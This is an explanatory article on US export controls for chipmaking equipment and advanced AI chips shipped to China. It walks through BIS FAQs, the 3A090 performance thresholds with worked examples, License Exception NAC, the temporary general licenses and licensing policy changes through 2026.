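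As a result, a US company can ship a simple finished machine to an older chip factory without a license, but needs a license to ship listed parts to a Chinese company that would build the same machine. One commenter called this inconsistent. BIS replied that it fit the aim of keeping China from making its own equipment.

The toolmaking control does not cover spare parts for machines already in operation, but if a machine makes advanced chips, the factory control may require a license for the part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this unclear in its December 2023 FAQs when it said, immediately after describing the factory control, that using an unlisted part to repair a finished item is neither "production" nor "development". Applied to the factory control, this statement would let suppliers send spare parts to advanced factories without a license, contrary to what BIS had indicated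 in October. BIS probably meant it to apply only to toolmaking.

The narrower control apparently still covers foreign toolmakers, though this is also uncertain. In one October 2023 reply, BIS described the control as applying to recipients headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. But in the December FAQs, it said that an allied toolmaker needs a license to upgrade its own machine at an older Chinese factory, and that a temporary general license from October 2023 permits this.

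In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that US controls were helping Chinese toolmakers. It cited an analysis which found that local manufacturers won 47.25% of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders between January and August 2023. It also said that restrictions on servicing Western machines were pushing makers of older chips to buy Chinese equipment. The association gave no earlier figure, so it is hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

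### Advanced factories owned by foreign companies

The control also covers advanced chip factories in China that belong to foreign companies. Their supplies were at risk from October 2022, and BIS privately gave some of these companies permission to continue. The October 2022 FAQs include a question about reports that these authorizations lasted one year and that other companies had received letters covering their supply chains. Suppliers wanted to know whether they would see the letters and how they could tell if one was genuine.

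The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it had issued authorizations in limited cases. It said the holder should give the supplier a copy directly, and the two should decide together whether a transaction meets the terms. It did not offer to verify the authorizations, so a supplier had to trust a document from its customer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, relying on media reports, counted four factories with such permission. It appreciated the relief but objected to granting it through private letters, because shippers were left unsure what they could send and chipmakers plan years ahead. It asked for a public general license lasting at least two years, and for a long-term policy.

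BIS agreed in October 2023 that companies needed longer-term permission, and called the letters a short-term bridge. It pointed the factories to ordinary licenses, which generally last four years, and to "validated end-user" status, which lets a company in China that BIS has approved receive specified items without individual licenses. When asked a year earlier about using this status for allied companies' plants, Kendler had replied that several allied countries already had companies with it, and that case-by-case license review should be sufficient.

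In October 2023, BIS broadened the validated end-user approvals of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. In August 2025, it announced it would revoke those approvals at the end of the year. It said it intended to license the companies to run their existing factories in China, but not to expand or upgrade them. Both companies then received annual licenses for 2026, which returned them to the one-year planning horizon that SIA had complained about.

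## Which chips are controlled, and what did the temporary general license allow?

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it was very fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A800 had slower connections, so it was not controlled until BIS dropped the data-exchange test a year later. A temporary general license let some companies keep sending controlled chips to China for testing and assembly, but not for sale there. It expired on 7 April 2023.

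### The 2022 threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote two tests into ECCN 3A090, and a chip had to meet both.

One test is whether the chip can exchange data with other chips at a total of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), adding up both directions and all connections except those to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

The other threshold is for processing. Exporters multiply the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the number of bits in each operation, and the chip meets the threshold if the result is 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second meets it exactly (300 × 16 = 4,800), as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

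Exporters must use the chip's theoretical maximum speed, taking the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest result counts. However, BIS uses the speed without "sparsity", a feature that lets many AI chips skip zeros in the data, although brochures often quote the higher speed it allows.

ECCN 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain at least one chip over the limit. BIS also created a much lower tier, 3A991.p, for chips with at least 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s. The list itself requires a license for these chips only when they go to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but end-use controls can still apply to them in China.

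The 3A090 control depends on what a chip can do, regardless of the buyer's intended use. When asked at the October 2022 briefing which AI parameters BIS had considered, Kendler said the controls are not tied to any definition of artificial intelligence.

BIS also restricted Chinese designs for such chips. A company headquartered in China may need a license to send its production technology abroad, for example to a factory in Taiwan, if it developed the technology with software subject to the EAR.

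### Nvidia's A100 and A800

Nvidia's published specifications give the following results.

| | A100 | A800 | 2022 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed without sparsity | 312 TOPS | 312 TOPS | |
| Speed × 16 bits | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 |
| Links to other Nvidia chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | |
| Link to the rest of the computer | 64 GB/s | 64 GB/s | |
| Total transfer rate | 664 GB/s | 464 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
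| Controlled under 3A090? | Yes | No | |

Nvidia offered the A800 to Chinese customers after the rule came out. A single A800 calculates as fast as an A100, but its links to other chips are slower. This matters mostly when many chips work on one task, such as training a large AI model, and even then it only slows the work down.

A questioner at the briefing said that BIS had sent letters to Nvidia and AMD several weeks before the rule, requiring licenses for the A100 and some other chips. Computer makers had received no letters and wanted to know how the requirement applied to them. Kendler would not comment on the letters, but said that the rule now applied. She confirmed that 21 October 2022 was the last day to ship 4A090 computers to China without a license. The license requirement took effect that same day, so shipping by the 20th would have been safer.

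### What the first two sets of FAQs add

The October 2022 and January 2023 FAQs mention the 3A090 parameters only in an answer about encryption products. They do not give the thresholds, which Kendler had stated at her briefing.

Many chips and servers have encryption functions, which can put them in a separate part of the Commerce Control List. Companies can often export these products under License Exception ENC, which covers encryption items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 FAQs confirm that a product classified under encryption entry 5A992 still needs a license if it meets the parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. The encryption requirements also apply, and the exporter cannot use ENC. Without this clarification, a company could have argued that an encryption function exempted its chip from the new control.

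The answer cites § 742.6(a)(9) for the license requirement, but the October 2022 rule put that requirement in § 742.6(a)(6). The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the whole answer, including this citation, in January 2023.

When a US company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the EAR generally treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's country. According to the FAQs, BIS exempted deemed exports from the new China controls, so an American chip designer does not need a license under those controls to share 3A090 technology with a Chinese engineer in California. The designer does need a license to share it with an engineer from Iran, North Korea or Syria, because separate anti-terrorism controls also cover the technology.

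Even then, people who had lawfully received the technology before the new ECCNs took effect do not need a license to keep receiving it, but they need one for different technology, even under the same ECCN. In the rule, BIS had stated this only for technology related to the lower tier of chips and computers. The FAQ extends it to the new ECCNs generally, on the reasoning that people retain what they have learned.

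Licenses issued before the rule remain valid until they expire, unless BIS suspends or revokes them or adds conditions. Existing license exceptions allow companies to repair controlled chips and update software that they lawfully exported.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS removed the data-exchange test from 3A090. It kept the processing calculation under a new name, "total processing performance" (TPP), and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimeters. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992, the same as the A100, so it now needed a license too.

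The density test is aimed at smaller chips that a buyer could combine to replace a large one. BIS set these thresholds:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

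The area in the density calculation is harder to establish than it looks, because one package can hold several dies, or pieces of silicon. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors count. One questioner pointed out that this may differ from the die size in the manufacturer's specifications. In its December 2023 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained what to include:

| Part of the package | Does its area count? |
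|---|---|
| SRAM (fast memory) on the same die as the logic | Yes |
| Logic dies stacked on top of each other | Yes, every level |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of separate memory dies | No |
| Chiplets (small dies combined in one package) with planar transistors | No |

A larger area lowers the density, so counting SRAM and stacked logic makes a chip less likely to be controlled, while leaving out HBM and planar chiplets makes it more likely.

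A hypothetical data-center chip has a TPP of 3,000. Its package contains a 500 mm² non-planar logic die, including 150 mm² of SRAM, a 100 mm² planar chiplet, and 400 mm² of HBM. Only the logic die's area counts, so the density is 3,000 ÷ 500 = 6.0, and the chip falls under 3A090.a. An exporter who wrongly added the planar chiplet would get 3,000 ÷ 600 = 5.0 and classify the chip under 3A090.b, where an exception might allow its export to China without a license.

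When asked about a die that uses non-planar transistors only in certain parts, BIS said it knew of no such logic die and offered to respond to concrete examples, which left the question partly open.

### The notified license exception

That exception is License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing). In October 2023 it covered data-center chips in 3A090.b and chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as powerful gaming chips.

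Exporters must notify BIS before using license exception NAC to send chips to Macau, to a country under a US arms embargo (including China), or to a company headquartered in any of those places, wherever the company is located. Exports to other countries that the exception covers do not require notification, and neither do transfers within a country. In April 2024, BIS moved these exports and transfers to a separate exception.

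An exporter notifies BIS through the SNAP-R system, giving the chip's TPP and density, the quantity and value, the parties and the expected use. It must also document whether the chip is designed or marketed for data centers or consumers. An exporter that does not know the density can authorize BIS to ask the designer, though BIS expects exporters will usually have the figure. Each notification can list up to six items but only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party.

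BIS then has 25 calendar days to decide whether to require a license. On the 25th day, if BIS has not contacted the exporter, its tracking system shows whether the exporter can use NAC and, if so, provides a confirmation number for the customs filing.

NAC works much like a quick license application. In the 25 days, BIS checks the chip's specifications. It says it also considers the quantity, the buyer and the use, and can require a license if they raise security concerns. Because these factors also matter, BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips. A confirmation is valid only for the exporter that requested it, so several companies may have to notify BIS about the same product.

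Some chips meet the 3A090 parameters but belong under another ECCN, such as one for encryption. BIS classifies these chips under new paragraphs ending in ".z", which keep the original license requirements and add the new ones. An encryption chip must therefore meet the conditions of both License Exceptions NAC and ENC. Exporters of ".z" items must file electronic export information even for shipments below the usual $2,500 threshold.

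### Thresholds and licensing policy since 2023

BIS built on the 2023 thresholds in December 2024 by adding 3A090.c, which covers HBM itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then revised 3A090.a and added a note. Under the note, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data-center chip unless, for example, an approved company confirms that the chip has few enough transistors. This makes it harder for a designer to understate a controlled chip's performance in order to get it made.

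The main change for China is in how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications. Since 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has made chips eligible for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The thresholds in 3A090 still apply, so a chip below these limits can still need a license, but the exporter has a better chance of getting one.

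BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to the manufacturers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900, so the limit is just above the AMD chip's TPP. Both chips have more than three times the TPP of the A100, which BIS restricted in 2022.

The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from US customers.
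- Total shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company ships to US customers for use in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States first to qualify for case-by-case review.

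Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a realistic chance of approval. BIS has amended its chip rules often, so exporters should check the current text before relying on these figures.

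### The first temporary general license

Many companies sell chips outside China but use Chinese plants to test or assemble them. Without an exemption, the October 2022 rule would have required a license to send a controlled chip to such a plant, even if every finished product went to Europe.

From 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023, a temporary general license allowed companies to send 3A090 and 4A090 items to or within China for integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution. It also covered related software and technology. Companies headquartered in Country Groups D:1, D:5 or E, which include China, Russia and Iran, could not use it.

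Goods shipped under the temporary general license could not go to an end user or ultimate consignee in China. The license was meant to protect supply chains for customers elsewhere, and letting the chips stay in China would have defeated the purpose of 3A090. The license did not override the Entity List or other restrictions on users and uses. Before each shipment, the exporter had to record the recipient's name, full address and headquarters location.

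It was less clear whether the plant in China could be Chinese-owned. At the briefing, someone asked whether the headquarters condition applied to outside assembly and test companies or only to the exporter. Kendler answered that companies outside the three country groups could send items to "parties in China" for intermediate steps, provided no other license requirement applied and the items were not ultimately for a party in China. She did not mention any condition on the plant's ownership, so an American designer could apparently use a Chinese-owned one. The duty to record the recipient's headquarters also makes more sense if those headquarters could be in China.

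Her answer does not cover what happens if a Chinese-owned test plant then passes the chips to a Chinese packaging company. The TGL authorized transfers within China only by companies that met the headquarters condition, so the designer may have had to arrange that transfer itself.

### What happened when it expired

Kendler said at the briefing that BIS would review license applications case by case once the TGL expired. Export Compliance Daily reported that she repeated this in January 2023. But in the rule, BIS said it would review these applications under § 742.6(b)(10), which sets a presumption of denial for 3A090 and 4A090 items. That paragraph's exception is for chipmaking items going to US and allied companies' operations in China, and a finished chip sent for testing is not a chipmaking item.

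Kendler also said at the briefing that US and allied companies' facilities would get case-by-case review. She may have had those facilities in mind, but case-by-case review for them would not help a company using a Chinese-owned test plant, and the regulation does not extend it to chips. BIS could still approve an application despite the presumption, but companies could not count on the more favorable policy she described.

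BIS had invited companies to explain why it should extend the TGL. The amendment history of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736—General Orders*, which contained the TGL, lists no changes between 18 January and 25 October 2023. The TGL therefore expired on schedule, and companies that still wanted to use Chinese plants for these steps needed individual licenses.

### The 2023 licenses and the toolmaker scenarios

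BIS created two new temporary general licenses in the October 2023 rules, which took effect on 17 November, more than seven months after the first license expired. One again allowed steps such as assembly and testing in China for chips destined elsewhere. The other helped US and allied toolmakers that buy parts from Chinese suppliers. It lifted only the license requirement in the toolmaking control, and BIS's 2024 version limits it to items that the Commerce Control List controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons.

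The December 2023 FAQs apply the toolmaking TGL to two scenarios. In the first, a Chinese chipmaker asks a US or allied toolmaker to upgrade one of the toolmaker's own machines at a factory that makes only older chips. BIS said the upgrade counts as "development" and needs authorization, which the TGL provides. The toolmaker is in effect improving its own product and selling it to the chipmaker, which is different from China developing its own tools. The toolmaker still directs the work, even though its customer asked for the upgrade. It could also direct another manufacturer to ship the equipment, including one headquartered outside the United States and allied countries.

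In the second scenario, a US or allied company in China needs to upgrade or repair its chipmaking equipment, so it directs a Chinese company to produce parts or equipment classified under 3B001, an entry for chipmaking machines. BIS said, without explanation, that the Chinese company could then transfer these items within China under the TGL at the other company's written direction.

That one-word answer is hard to reconcile with the 2024 text, because BIS controls 3B001 items for national security as well as anti-terrorism reasons. The TGL could clearly cover simpler components that the Chinese company needs to make the parts, but the question was about transferring the finished parts. A cautious company would have asked BIS before relying on the answer.

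BIS extended the toolmaking TGL to newly controlled chipmaking equipment in December 2024, according to its notice *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024). Both TGLs have since lapsed. An editorial note in BIS's *Part 736* gives 1 January 2026 as the end date for the amendments that added the chip TGL. By 15 April 2026, BIS had replaced the text of both TGLs with the word "Reserved". A toolmaker planning the upgrade in the first scenario can therefore no longer rely on the FAQ and must apply for an individual license.
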